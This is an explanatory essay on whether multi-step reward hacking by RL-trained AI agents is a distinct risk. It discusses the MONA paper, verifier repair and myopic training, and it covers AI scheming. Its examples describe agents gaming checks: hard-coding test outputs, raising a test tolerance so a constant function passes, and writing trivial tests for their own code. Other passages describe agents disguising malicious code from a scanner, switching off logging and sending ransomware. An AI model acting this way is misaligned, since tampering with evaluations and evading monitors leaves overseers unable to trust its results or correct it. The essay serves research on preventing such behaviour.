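# Whether multi-step reward hacking is a distinct risk from single-step reward hacking

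## What single-step and multi-step reward hacking mean

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns an AI system a high score in training but that its designers would reject if they understood it. Researchers have long seen it in video games and simulated robots. It became a practical concern once developers began to train language models as agents, which carry out tasks through many actions using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. A single-step hack takes one action, while a multi-step hack needs several that work together, perhaps with an early action setting up a much later one. Researchers disagree on whether multi-step hacks are a distinct risk that needs its own countermeasures or just the familiar faults in tests and scoring rules, exploited over more actions.

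### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts a task many times and changes according to the scores it gets, called rewards. The agent observes something about its situation and takes an action. The environment (a game, a simulated robot, a folder of code) responds, and the agent may receive a reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that receives positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, and training adjusts the model's weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

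*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), the Google DeepMind paper that split reward hacking into single-step and multi-step kinds, defines a step as ending at the next reward, or at the next response from the environment that the agent could react to. For a coding agent, one step might be a single edit to a file, or a command and its output.

One complete attempt is a trajectory. Its return is the sum of its rewards, and ordinary training tries to make the expected return as large as possible. Later rewards often count for somewhat less, by way of a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

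return = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

Much of the earlier reinforcement learning on language models involved only one step, so there was no need to distinguish single-step from multi-step reward hacking. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes training on human preferences as a degenerate case with a single step, in which the model receives a prompt, writes one response, gets one score, and the episode ends. A multi-step hack cannot occur in this setting because it requires the model to act, see what happened and act again.

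An outcome reward is given at the end of a task, while a process reward is given for individual steps. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) describes a typical trajectory for a language-model agent as a repeated sequence of observation, reasoning and action, with one reward at the end for completing the task. A verifier, which may be a set of tests, a script or another model acting as judge, decides whether the task counts as solved. *AgentPRM* (2025) applies the same distinction to models that score agents, where one kind grades the whole trajectory and the other grades actions or intermediate states within it.

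An outcome reward depends only on the final result, not on the steps that led to it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared a language model trained only on whether its final answers to school arithmetic problems were right with one trained to imitate worked solutions step by step. Their error rates were similar, at 23.5 and 22.3 percent, but among the correct answers, human graders found faulty reasoning in 19.8 percent of the first model's solutions and 11.4 percent of the second's. One of those faulty solutions included the claim that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still arrived at the right total. There is nothing sinister in this mistake, but it shows that a verifier that checks only results rewards faulty reasoning as much as sound reasoning when both produce the right answer.

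### Task length and optimization horizon

People use the word "horizon" for two different quantities, which confuses the debate about multi-step hacking. One is task length, the number of steps or amount of work a task takes. The other is the optimization horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards the training method credits to an action. A developer can change either one without changing the other.

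If a task gives a single reward of 1 fifty steps after the first action, that action gets credit for about 0.61 of the reward when γ is 0.99, about 0.005 when γ is 0.9, and none when γ is 0. The task is the same length in all three cases. Training with γ at 0 is called myopic because each action is judged only by the reward that directly follows it. A blunter method is a cut-off, which excludes rewards beyond the next M steps from the sum.

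Task length and optimization horizon (how far ahead developers credit rewards in training) are separate quantities, and evidence about one does not carry over to the other. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks that occupy an agent for hours, reports several attempted exploits that took 30 to 40 steps or more, but this does not show what optimization horizon the models were trained with. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues varied only the optimization horizon and kept the task, a small grid puzzle, the same. Their two experiments with language models had just two steps per episode, which is enough for a multi-step hack.

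Process rewards do not by themselves shorten the horizon. If training still adds later rewards to the credit for an early step, the early step that earns the most credit is one that looks fine to its grader and also leads to large rewards later.

### Reward hacking and specification gaming

Specification gaming is the older and broader name for reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use it for behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. They had collected around sixty examples by then. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. They count the training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward.

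Definitions of reward hacking focus more on the reward itself than definitions of specification gaming do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards don't match the designer's actual preferences, and defines reward hacking as a policy exploiting that mismatch to gain high reward. In practice, reward hacking and specification gaming cover mostly the same cases, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists specification gaming, reward gaming and reward tampering together as synonyms or closely related terms.

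A surprising solution is not necessarily a hack. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later admired. Its designers had asked for a win and wanted one, so the move was not a hack. Krakovna and colleagues place that move and the flipped block on the same spectrum, but concede that they have no objective way to tell where a new solution belongs on it, so the definition of a hack depends partly on the designer's judgement.

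OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example of reward hacking. Researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat racing game in which the player is supposed to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappeared after each hit, and it drove in a wide circle, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

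The hack depended on the track as much as on the scoring rule. Retelling the story ten years later, Dharna and colleagues say the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been laid out a little differently or if there had been no lagoon.

### One step or several

Farquhar and colleagues define single-step reward hacking as a policy taking an undesired action and receiving a high reward for it. They define multi-step reward hacking as a policy following a strategy over several steps that the designer would reject but that earns a high total reward, where two or more of the steps were "jointly necessary but individually insufficient for the overall return".

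Suppose the agent has to write a function that computes the postage for a parcel. The task description lists ten parcels with their correct prices, the verifier tests exactly those ten, and the reward is the fraction of tests that pass. The agent completes the hack in a single edit by writing a table of the ten prices and having the function look them up. All ten tests pass and the reward is 1.00, but the function is useless for any other parcel.

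The developer notices and replaces the ten tests with a hundred parcels that the agent never sees. A function that genuinely calculates prices now scores 0.94, because it gets a few awkward cases wrong. But the verifier accepts any price within a set tolerance of the correct one, and it reads that tolerance from a settings file in the agent's working folder. At step 3 the agent raises the tolerance from 0.01 to 1,000, with a note about rounding differences. At step 9 it submits a function that returns 10 for every parcel. No parcel costs more than 80, so every answer falls within the tolerance and the reward is again 1.00.

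To apply the definition, take away one of the two steps and leave everything else in place:

| | Tolerance left at 0.01 | Tolerance raised to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No working function handed in | 0 of 100 pass, reward 0.00 | 0 of 100 pass, reward 0.00 |
| Function that always returns 10 | 2 of 100 pass, reward 0.02 | 100 of 100 pass, reward 1.00 |

Raising the tolerance earns nothing by itself, since there is no price to compare. The constant function earns 0.02 by itself, thanks to two parcels that happen to cost 10. Only the pair is worth having. (Had the agent needed to open a file to learn the ten prices in the first case, that cheat too would have taken two steps, so a good deal hangs on where one draws the boundaries.)

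The example also shows why the optimization horizon matters. When the agent raises the tolerance, its immediate reward is zero. Ordinary training reinforces the step only because a reward of 1.00 arrives six steps later, and with γ at 0.99 about 0.94 of it flows back. Myopic training passes none of it back. The lookup table earns its reward immediately, so shortening the horizon would not prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues say that their own proposal, which pairs myopic training with an overseer's forecast of how useful each step will be, cannot solve single-step hacking. Their programming experiment, in which an agent first writes tests and then code to pass them, includes both kinds of hack. The multi-step hack is writing correct but trivially easy tests, and the single-step hack is hard-coding the expected outputs in the second turn.

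Taken literally, the words "overall return" in the definition let a series of single-step hacks count as a multi-step hack. For example, an agent that flatters its user in ten successive replies, and earns a point each time, needs all ten replies to get its ten points. This meets the definition, although each reply is a complete hack in itself and myopic training would reinforce every one of them. The interesting cases are those in which an early step earns reward only through a later one.

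A step can be insufficient to earn the reward without looking harmless. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes the danger as strategies whose steps are "individually innocuous" but jointly produce an unintended result, which is a stronger condition than the definition contains. For example, a tolerance of 1,000 on prices below 80 is insufficient to earn the reward, but a reviewer who opened the settings file would see at once that something was wrong. Claims that multi-step hacks escape notice depend on the stronger condition, so they need evidence that real hacks meet it.

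The boat's circling, for example, counts as multi-step because steering into the lagoon and timing the turns earned reward only through later hits. Anyone who watched the screen for a minute could see it. A clearer example comes from the combat game StarCraft II, where designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields, which grow back. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agents learned to hold off from finishing a unit, which earned nothing at the time, and to attack it again once its shield had recovered. The researchers noticed and patched this, after which the agents found a way to break the simulator.

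### Three senses of "distinct"

Whether multi-step hacking is a distinct risk depends on what "distinct" means, and there are at least three candidates.

Multi-step reward hacking could be distinct from single-step reward hacking by definition, since hacks can be sorted by the number of steps they need. But that distinction is little help in deciding whether multi-step hacking is a distinct risk.

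Multi-step reward hacking could be a distinct risk by degree, if multi-step hacks were more frequent or more harmful than single-step ones. This has to be measured, and expectations so far go beyond the evidence. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that exploitation may become more pronounced when an agent can take a series of intermediate actions, but only as a topic for future work. In *SWE-Marathon*, no exploit earned a reward, even though the attempts were long.

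Multi-step reward hacking could also be distinct in that the fixes for single-step hacks don't stop it. This is the main dispute, because it affects what developers should do. In the postage example, the hidden tests stopped the lookup table but did nothing about the tolerance. But moving the settings file out of the agent's reach would have fixed the tolerance too, if somebody had thought of it. Uesato and colleagues described this choice in 2022, when they contrasted giving feedback on individual actions with improving the outcome measure each time it fails.

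Work on repairing verifiers has since become quite systematic. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) treats one class of loopholes as implementation defects in the verifier and searches for them before training starts. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) repairs verifiers repeatedly, because blocking one exploit can leave other routes open. The first position extends this approach to hacks of any length. It holds that a multi-step hack always exploits some defect in the verifier or the environment, and that developers can remove the hack by finding and repairing that defect, as they do with short hacks. Farquhar and colleagues take the opposing position that repairs only reach hacks somebody has noticed, so once agents pursue strategies their overseers cannot follow, developers will also have to limit how far into the future training credits an action's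 effects.

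## The arguments for and against treating multi-step exploits as a separate risk

In the blog post that accompanied the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues base their position on the assumptions that people can evaluate a single action more easily than a long trajectory, and that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous than multi-step ones. If both are true, a developer gains by training an agent that still hacks, but only in single steps. The post gives five arguments, most of them informal, and each has a reasonable reply.

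### More plans than anyone can review

An agent that acts many times can choose among far more plans than an agent that acts once. With five sensible options at each step, one step allows five plans and ten steps allow 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million. People can review only a few of these, so a longer trajectory leaves more room for a bad plan that nobody has considered. David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper, described this as a larger attack surface in a June 2025 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP.

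But even a single step by a language model has more possible outputs than anyone could review. A model that writes 200 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outputs, and one step by a coding agent can be much longer. Overseers also need to review only the plans the agent carries out, not every possible plan.

The distinction therefore depends on whether ten short steps are harder to judge than one long step containing the same amount of work. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that they are, because the environment can respond in different ways after each step, and the agent's next action depends on the response. A reviewer who approves the third step doesn't know what the agent will do at the ninth, whereas a reviewer of one long script can read all of it. This matters to anyone who has to approve actions in advance, but much less to someone who reads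 the complete log afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that very long or very consequential single steps are hard to evaluate.

### Early steps that corrupt later evaluation

Overseers judge an agent's work using tests, files, sensors and summaries. In a task with many steps, the agent may have altered any of these before the overseers use them. Bad work then scores well on a corrupted check, as it did with the raised tolerance in the postage example.

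But tampering doesn't require many steps. A single command can overwrite a test file and collect the reward. The obvious remedy for both short and long tampering is to keep the evaluation out of the agent's reach. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) studied the extreme case in which the agent can influence every source of feedback. They note that standard algorithms assume a secure reward function and can perform poorly without one. Their solution combines an overseer's approval with a "decoupled" procedure for collecting it, and they show that this gives the agent the right incentives for one natural class of corruption. They set out to address the agent's influence over its feedback, regardless of how many steps it takes to exert that influence.

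Developers can't always separate an agent from its evaluation. In the MONA programming experiment, the agent writes the tests that will grade its own code. This stands in for future settings where people depend on the agent for part of the evaluation. Farquhar and colleagues expect such settings to become more common as agents take on work with vague criteria for success. For example, developers can easily write hidden tests for a postage calculator but would struggle to write them for a business strategy. The case for treating multi-step exploits as a separate risk is therefore strong when people can't check the agent's work independently, and fairly weak when they can.

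### States no human has seen

Farquhar and colleagues give the most weight to an argument about unfamiliar situations. Over many steps, an agent can gradually reach situations that no human has experienced. People can't rely on their own understanding there, so they have to rely more on the numerical reward. But the reward's designers also had familiar situations in mind, so the reward is more likely to be wrong too.

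Their example is Move 37, which AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. They say no human overseer could have predicted how good it would turn out to be. Go's rules define winning exactly, but when a reward is imperfect, a baffling strategy with a high score could be a real discovery or could exploit a fault in the reward. They doubt that people can generally tell which.

Filan, who follows computer Go closely, objected that players made sense of Move 37 fairly quickly. Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo played it, and when he came back he thought hard about it instead of dismissing it. By Filan's account, which differs from the usual one, the commentators found the move unusual and couldn't see why it was best, but didn't think it was a blunder. He thought some opening moves by Go programs were better examples, because they look bad until someone plays out perhaps ten more moves of a game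 that lasts about 200. Lindner accepted that a team of experts who debated Move 37 at length might have come to approve of it.

The Go analogy shows that agents can find strategies people wouldn't foresee. But a developer who reviews behaviour afterwards only needs to recognise a bad strategy once it has played out. That is easy in Go because the result arrives within hours and anyone can understand it. Go offers no example of a strategy whose harm stays hidden for years, which would be much harder to recognise.

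Unfamiliarity is also a poor warning sign by itself. A commenter on the MONA blog post asked whether a benign superhuman agent would also routinely enter unfamiliar states. It surely would, so training that keeps agents out of such states also prevents some good discoveries. Farquhar and colleagues accept this loss, and say that an agent trained with MONA would find Move 37 difficult or impossible to learn.

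### Access and resources

Money, computing power and access to accounts help with almost any goal. Agents with very different goals would therefore all have reason to pursue them, which is why researchers call this pursuit a convergent instrumental subgoal. These resources take time to acquire and their benefits come later, so training that credits an action with distant rewards will tend to reinforce acquiring them. Farquhar and colleagues call this a particularly dangerous type of reward hacking, and think a single-step hack is more likely to produce behaviour that is merely useless. They imagine an agent trained to make a profit using a computer, which discovers that it can create email accounts and send ransomware.

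This argument is mainly about the optimization horizon and what the agent can reach, rather than the number of steps in the exploit. An exploit that takes fifty steps to alter a settings file in a sealed test environment gives the agent no power over anything else, while a single command on a live server can do serious damage. Farquhar and colleagues can treat single steps as low in impact partly because the developer chooses the step size in their scheme, and they advise keeping it well below the size at which one step could do unacceptable harm. Developers therefore have good reason to be careful about long horizons where agents can acquire real resources, but it doesn't follow that long exploits in general are different in kind.

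### Repair depends on detection

Farquhar and colleagues say that developers currently deal with most reward hacking by patching, which means noticing bad behaviour and changing the reward so that it no longer pays. They list four things that patching takes for granted:

1. The overseer can tell when a trajectory is bad.
2. The designers can find a fix that removes the problem without breaking the agent.
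3. They can turn the agent off and replace it with the patched one.
4. They can do all of this before the agent causes serious damage.

They say patching is usually reasonable for current systems, though designing a fix is often hard in practice. They expect detection, replacement and speed to become less reliable as agents improve. They foresee agents whose behaviour is ultimately undesired, although nobody can identify where it went wrong or even tell that it did. If multi-step exploits become this hard to detect before single-step ones do, patching will fail on them first.

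Adding a monitor may not help. In the ransomware example, a basic scanner of outgoing code would probably catch the agent. But if the developers then use the scanner's verdicts as a reward in ordinary training, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. This has been compared to antibiotic resistance, because training against a weak monitor selects for misbehaviour that the monitor can't detect.

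However, none of the four conditions depends on the number of steps. A flattering answer that the user never recognizes as flattery is a single-step hack, and developers can't patch that either until someone notices it. Whether developers can replace an agent in time depends on where they have deployed it. The argument applies specifically to multi-step hacks only if detection fails earlier or more often on them than on single-step hacks, which is an empirical claim. The argument also leaves out the possibility that developers could repair a flaw before any agent exploits it.

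### The case for repairing environments

The case against treating multi-step exploits as a separate risk starts from a premise both sides accept, that a long exploit, like a short one, needs a mismatch between the reward and what the designer wants. If a verifier measures the right thing and the agent can't tamper with it, no sequence of steps will earn a false reward.

Longer plans are then easier to stop, because blocking any one of the necessary steps breaks the plan. In the postage example, the developer could stop the exploit either by locking the settings file or by rejecting any function that returns the same price for every parcel, without having worked out the whole plan.

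A longer exploit also gives overseers more chances to catch the agent. Suppose a monitor has a 10 percent chance of flagging each step of an exploit, independently of the others. The chance that it flags at least one of n steps is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10 percent for one step, 65 percent for ten and 96 percent for thirty.

Lindner's explanation of why MONA works gives this some support. He told Filan that the early steps of reward tampering tend to look "really weird to humans", so an overseer would see no reason to reward them, even without knowing their purpose. If the steps look that odd, a monitor could flag them too, although raising an alarm takes more evidence than withholding approval.

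Long plans may also be harder for agents to learn. Farquhar and colleagues built an auction game in which two agents could have earned more by agreeing who would win each auction. The agents sometimes tried to collude but never did so consistently. Farquhar and colleagues think this was most likely due to problems with the training set-up.

Finally, some defences don't require anyone to foresee the plan. Tests hidden from the agent check its final result, however it got there. Locking a file blocks every plan that involves editing it. A developer can also prevent an agent that uses a computer from permanently deleting files, without predicting why it might try to.

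These arguments are strong for work that a developer can specify well and confine to a closed environment, but weaker elsewhere. Blocking a step breaks only the plans that use it, and the StarCraft agents found a new exploit once researchers had patched the old one. Hidden tests cover only what their author thought to test. Farquhar and colleagues point out that in open-ended settings there are usually many ways to reach any outcome, so it is hard to draw a safe boundary around the agent's actions.

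The monitoring calculation is also fragile, because it assumes the monitor's chances of detecting the exploit at each step are independent. An agent that has learned to evade the monitor may evade it at every step, and an early step could switch off the logging. If the monitor has a blind spot that covers the whole plan, it is no more likely to detect an exploit with thirty steps than an exploit with one.

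The view that environments just need repairing is implicit in recent work on verifiers and in much of what developers do, including the patching that Farquhar and colleagues describe. Companies that train agents have a commercial reason to favour this view, since repairs let them keep training for final outcomes, while a shorter horizon may reduce performance. Anyone who sells training environments would also profit from demand for better ones. Farquhar and colleagues have interests too, as they work for Google DeepMind, which trains such agents, and are defending MONA, a method they developed.

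### What the MONA authors concede

The two sides hardly disagree about the systems of early 2025. Farquhar and colleagues wrote that MONA was probably unnecessary for those systems, and advised developers to increase monitoring and detection before using it. They thought reward hacking could probably still be detected and patched before it caused catastrophic harm. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures of some safety property and don't trust the monitor to catch them all.

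Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, was blunter in the discussion under the blog post, writing that there "isn't much serious reward hacking going on at all", let alone the multi-step kind, and that developers therefore probably wouldn't want to use MONA. In his June 2025 interview with Filan, Lindner said he was significantly more worried about multi-step hacking than single-step hacking, but he was talking about the future. He expected multi-step hacking to be more severe and "much, much harder to fix", assuming developers would train agents over long horizons.

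Shah's remark about "little serious reward hacking" is out of date and no longer a good reason to put the question off. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current AIs as "routinely" taking unintended actions to score well, such as hard-coding test cases, training on the test set and downplaying issues. These examples don't confirm the rest of the MONA paper's argument, since an agent can hard-code test cases in a single step, and people evidently noticed all of these hacks.

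The remaining disagreement is about whether patching will stop working as agents improve, and whether anyone would notice if it did. Farquhar and colleagues argue that researchers should develop alternatives before patching fails, because by then developers may no longer be able to rely on their own ratings of the agent.

### Learned goals

Other critics think the danger comes mainly from what the agent comes to want, however many steps its exploits take. In his 2020 essay *Arguments Against Myopic Training*, Richard Ngo questioned the value of shortening the agent's horizon. He argued that under myopic training an overseer still has to judge how useful each action will be later, by imagining its consequences.

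Filan retells Ngo's example of an AI writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines how the book will turn out. The book will be propaganda in favour of AI, but the overseer doesn't realise this, or notices only that it will sell well, and approves the paragraph. The AI has then received an immediate reward for the first step of a long plan that the overseer would reject if they understood it. The short training horizon doesn't prevent this, because the step was rewarded without any credit from future rewards. In effect, the multi-step hack has become a single-step hack of the overseer's judgement.

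Lindner agreed that such a strategy could be optimal under myopic training but thought an agent was unlikely to learn it. Training proceeds by small improvements, and he expected the early steps of a bad plan to earn less approval than honest work. Filan replied that small improvements might be enough if the overseer is easy to fool. In his example, an AI that makes chemicals happens to produce one that leaves the overseer slightly woozy and well disposed. If the overseer foresaw approving of it, and took that as a reason to approve now, training would push the AI towards stronger versions.

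Filan concluded that the danger arises when an overseer foresees a plan's good result but not the bad means. An overseer who foresees neither has no reason to approve the plan, and one who foresees both will reject it. Lindner thought the dangerous case was uncommon, but he conceded that it could arise if the overseer relied on a prediction market, where some traders might spot the high reward without caring how the AI obtained it.

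A similar problem affects the argument about access and resources. An overseer who approves whatever seems useful will also approve of acquiring money and access, at least until it looks excessive. But someone who can recognise the excess could also penalise it in an ordinary reward. The advantage of approval over reward therefore depends on whether people judge actions better than they score outcomes.

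Training with a shorter horizon also doesn't determine how the model thinks. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might have goals that differ from its reward, and that within a single step it could reason about those goals and choose an action that commits its future self to pursuing them. Myopic training gives the model no incentive to do this, but it might select, for other reasons, the kind of agent that does it anyway. They call this a reasonable concern and credit it largely to discussions like Ngo's.

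Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, calls a reward behaviourist if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world, which covers almost every reward in use. Under such a reward, punishing an AI for stealing is no different from punishing it for getting caught. Overseers never catch everything, so training rewards "follow the rules" less consistently than "follow the rules unless you can get away with it". He expects the AI to end up with the second motive and then to scheme, pretending to cooperate while looking for chances to do something much worse.

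On this account, small, short exploits can teach the motive. In the comments, Byrnes compares the AI to a child who gets a thrill from climbing play structures and comes to want to go to outer space. It is trivial to stop the child from commandeering a rocket, but very hard to prevent the wish, because that would mean keeping the child from ever climbing anything.

If Byrnes is right, both sides of the debate about length have a problem. Preventing long exploits in training won't remove the motive if undetected single-step hacks can teach it, and repairing environments won't remove it unless the repairs leave almost nothing for the agent to get away with. Byrnes anticipates the objection that AI companies have a strong incentive to solve reward hacking and are already making progress. He agrees that they can train away obvious misbehaviour, such as the lies told by OpenAI's o3 model. But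 he thinks the usual incentives won't be enough to deal with an AI that behaves well until it can get away with something worse.

His argument is mostly about a hypothetical future AI that learns as the human brain does, and he is more cautious about language models. He thinks the short horizons in much of their current training limit the damage, though he expects developers to give up some of that protection to get more capable models. A commenter on his post, apparently Shah, put more weight on the horizon, arguing that an AI should want to seek power in secret only if doing so benefits it within the period that its rewards cover, which is currently short. The commenter added that Byrnes's case supports "this might happen" better than "this is doomed". Byrnes answered that his ten-year-old son has a thirty-year career plan, so a mind can plan much further ahead than its own history of rewards.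 This seems right about people, but it is an open question whether it carries over to language models.

Long horizons could still matter as a cause of dangerous goals. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to care about what happens after the training episode ends, which is the kind of goal that motivates scheming. He thinks developers could instill such goals with long episodes, or with short ones designed to encourage long-term planning. Counting the steps in an exploit would miss the risk from short episodes.

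A less ambitious motive would also be enough for reward hacking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) describes the classic reward-seeker as an AI that wants high reward on the current episode. Such an AI would have no preference between a short exploit and a long one that earned the same reward. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to study when training would select for this kind of reasoning. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very improbable and still come to dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough. This is a hypothesis, but if it holds for real systems, developers would need to monitor the variety of their training tasks as well as the optimization horizon.

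## What formal analysis settles and what has to be tested

### Where one step ends

The number of steps in an exploit depends partly on how the developer has set up the agent. In the postage example, the agent raised the tolerance at step 3 and at step 9 submitted a function that always returns 10. An agent that can run scripts could do both in one step, with a short script that edits the settings file, writes the function and submits it. The files would end up the same and the reward would still be 1.00. But under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, this would be a single-step hack, because the agent has no chance to react while the script runs.

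So a developer can turn a multi-step hack into a single-step one, or the reverse, without changing the task, the reward or the model. The number of steps also depends on which copy of a model is treated as the agent. If an agent hands a job to a second copy of itself, which takes forty actions and reports back, the job is one step for the first copy and forty for the second.

Farquhar and colleagues think most environments have a natural step, such as one turn of dialogue or one web request, and they want developers to shrink steps until overseers can evaluate each one accurately. They note that larger steps have much the same effect as a longer optimization horizon. If one step covers the whole task, myopic training becomes ordinary training, because the reward for the next action is the reward for everything the agent does. Any claim that myopic training prevents multi-step hacks therefore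 depends on how the task is divided into steps.

### A whole trajectory as one action

When developers train on outcome reward alone, the boundaries between steps matter even less. Wang and colleagues write the standard objective for training language models on human preferences as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y is the whole response and r is its score. The second term penalises the model for drifting away from a reference model, and β sets the size of the penalty. There are no steps in this formula. With a trajectory in place of y, it describes an agent that gets one score for fifty actions just as well as a chatbot that gets one score for a paragraph.

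Training also changes the model in the same way. The simplest method, called policy gradient, records the reward R for an attempt and adjusts the model's weights in proportion to

R · (∇log π(a₁) + ∇log π(a₂) + … + ∇log π(a_H))

Each term in the brackets is the direction that makes one of the agent's H actions more likely in the situation where the agent took it. The environment's responses don't depend on the weights, so they contribute no terms. The same R multiplies every term. If the postage agent gets 1.00, training reinforces raising the tolerance, submitting the constant function, and whatever the agent did at the other seven steps. This plain version of the method in effect treats the whole sequence as one very long action. More elaborate methods divide the credit more finely by estimating at each step how much reward is still to come.

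For scoring purposes, a fifty-step exploit is a single-step hack with a lot of detail, but that description leaves out how the environment responds between actions and how the agent can change course. Suppose an agent has two options at each of three steps. If it must commit to all three in advance, it has 2³ = 8 possible plans. If the environment can respond in two ways after each of the first two steps, the agent could face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different situations, which gives it 2⁷ = 128 possible strategies.

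A script can also react, for example by trying a backup file if the settings file is locked, but its text contains every branch. The log of a multi-step attempt shows only the branch the agent took. What the agent would have done otherwise depends on the model's weights, which nobody can read the way they can read a script.

Reviewers can measure an exploit better by counting the times the agent relied on a response than by counting its actions. Thirty edits amount to one plan if the agent would have made them whatever the responses were, but even two actions can be a real multi-step exploit if the second depends on what the agent learned from the first. Researchers could check this by rerunning an exploit with altered responses to see whether the agent's later actions change. The postage exploit would probably count as a single plan, since the agent learned nothing from editing the settings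 file that it needed at step 9. Myopic training would still discourage this exploit when the agent carries it out in two steps, because the cut in credit applies whether or not the agent reacts to the responses.

### Hackable rewards at any horizon

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy reward, which the designer uses in training. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

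J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

where J is a policy's expected return. In other words, it is possible to improve on the proxy while getting worse at the real task.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. This proxy is incomplete but safe, because whenever one set of rooms scores higher on it than another, the true reward is at least as high. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms.

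These robots choose a fixed set of rooms. The main theorem concerns agents that can also choose at random, and whose probability of taking any action in any situation can be raised or lowered slightly. For such agents, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value.

This is surprisingly strict, as a made-up one-step example shows. A developer values a readable working program at 1.0, an unreadable working program at 0.6 and a broken program at 0. The programs score 1, 1 and 0 on the tests, so a program the developer values less never scores higher than one the developer values more. But a model can still score higher on the tests than another model while being worth less to the developer. A model that always writes the unreadable program scores 1.0 and is worth 0.6, while one that writes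 the readable program 90 percent of the time and a broken one otherwise scores 0.9 and is worth 0.9.

Expected return is a sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy takes the action that earns it. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which changing the agent's behaviour raises the return fastest. If that direction differs between the proxy and the true reward, some small change in behaviour raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

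This argument doesn't depend on horizon. Skalse and colleagues make no assumptions about how the environment responds to actions, and they allow any discount factor from 0 to 1, so the theorem covers single-step tasks and myopic training as well as long tasks with full credit for distant rewards. Reward hacking therefore doesn't require a long horizon. The theorem is also a problem for the view that developers can reach safety by repairing verifiers, because a repaired verifier is still hackable if it ranks policies even slightly differently from the developer.

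However, a hackable reward may never lead to a hack. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", since it counts reversals that are tiny or that training would never encounter. It also counts policies that do badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward, though in their example an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process. If the agent can choose only from a finite set of policies, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected this result by adding a minor technical condition.) A neural network falls somewhere between a finite set of policies and complete freedom, since it can't adjust its behaviour in every situation separately. The theorem settles whether length is needed for a hack to be possible, but not how often hacks occur or how much damage they do.

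The horizon does matter when the error is in the simulation used for training rather than in the reward. Developers sometimes train agents in a simulation that responds differently from the real world, such as a mock payment service that approves every transaction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation of such a simulation in the same way, as a case where one policy earns a higher return in the simulation and another earns a higher return in reality. This can't happen if γ is 0, because the return then depends only on the immediate reward, not on where the action leads. For longer horizons, the paper derives a "safe horizon" within which a relaxed version of the guarantee still holds. This gives a formal argument for shorter horizons when the simulation is wrong, but the theorem about faulty rewards provides no equivalent.

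### More steps, more chances

A longer task gives an agent more opportunities to cheat, even if every cheat takes one step. Suppose each step offers an independent chance p of an exploit. The chance of at least one exploit over H steps is

1 − (1 − p)^H

If p is 0.3 percent, this comes to about 14 percent over 50 steps. The numbers are only an illustration, but they provide a baseline for experiments. With this p, the formula predicts that ordinary single-step hacks would be about 47 times as common in 50-step tasks as in one-step tasks, so finding that ratio wouldn't show that long exploits are different in kind. To show that, researchers would need to measure p on short tasks and find that hacks in long tasks are more common than the formula predicts from it.

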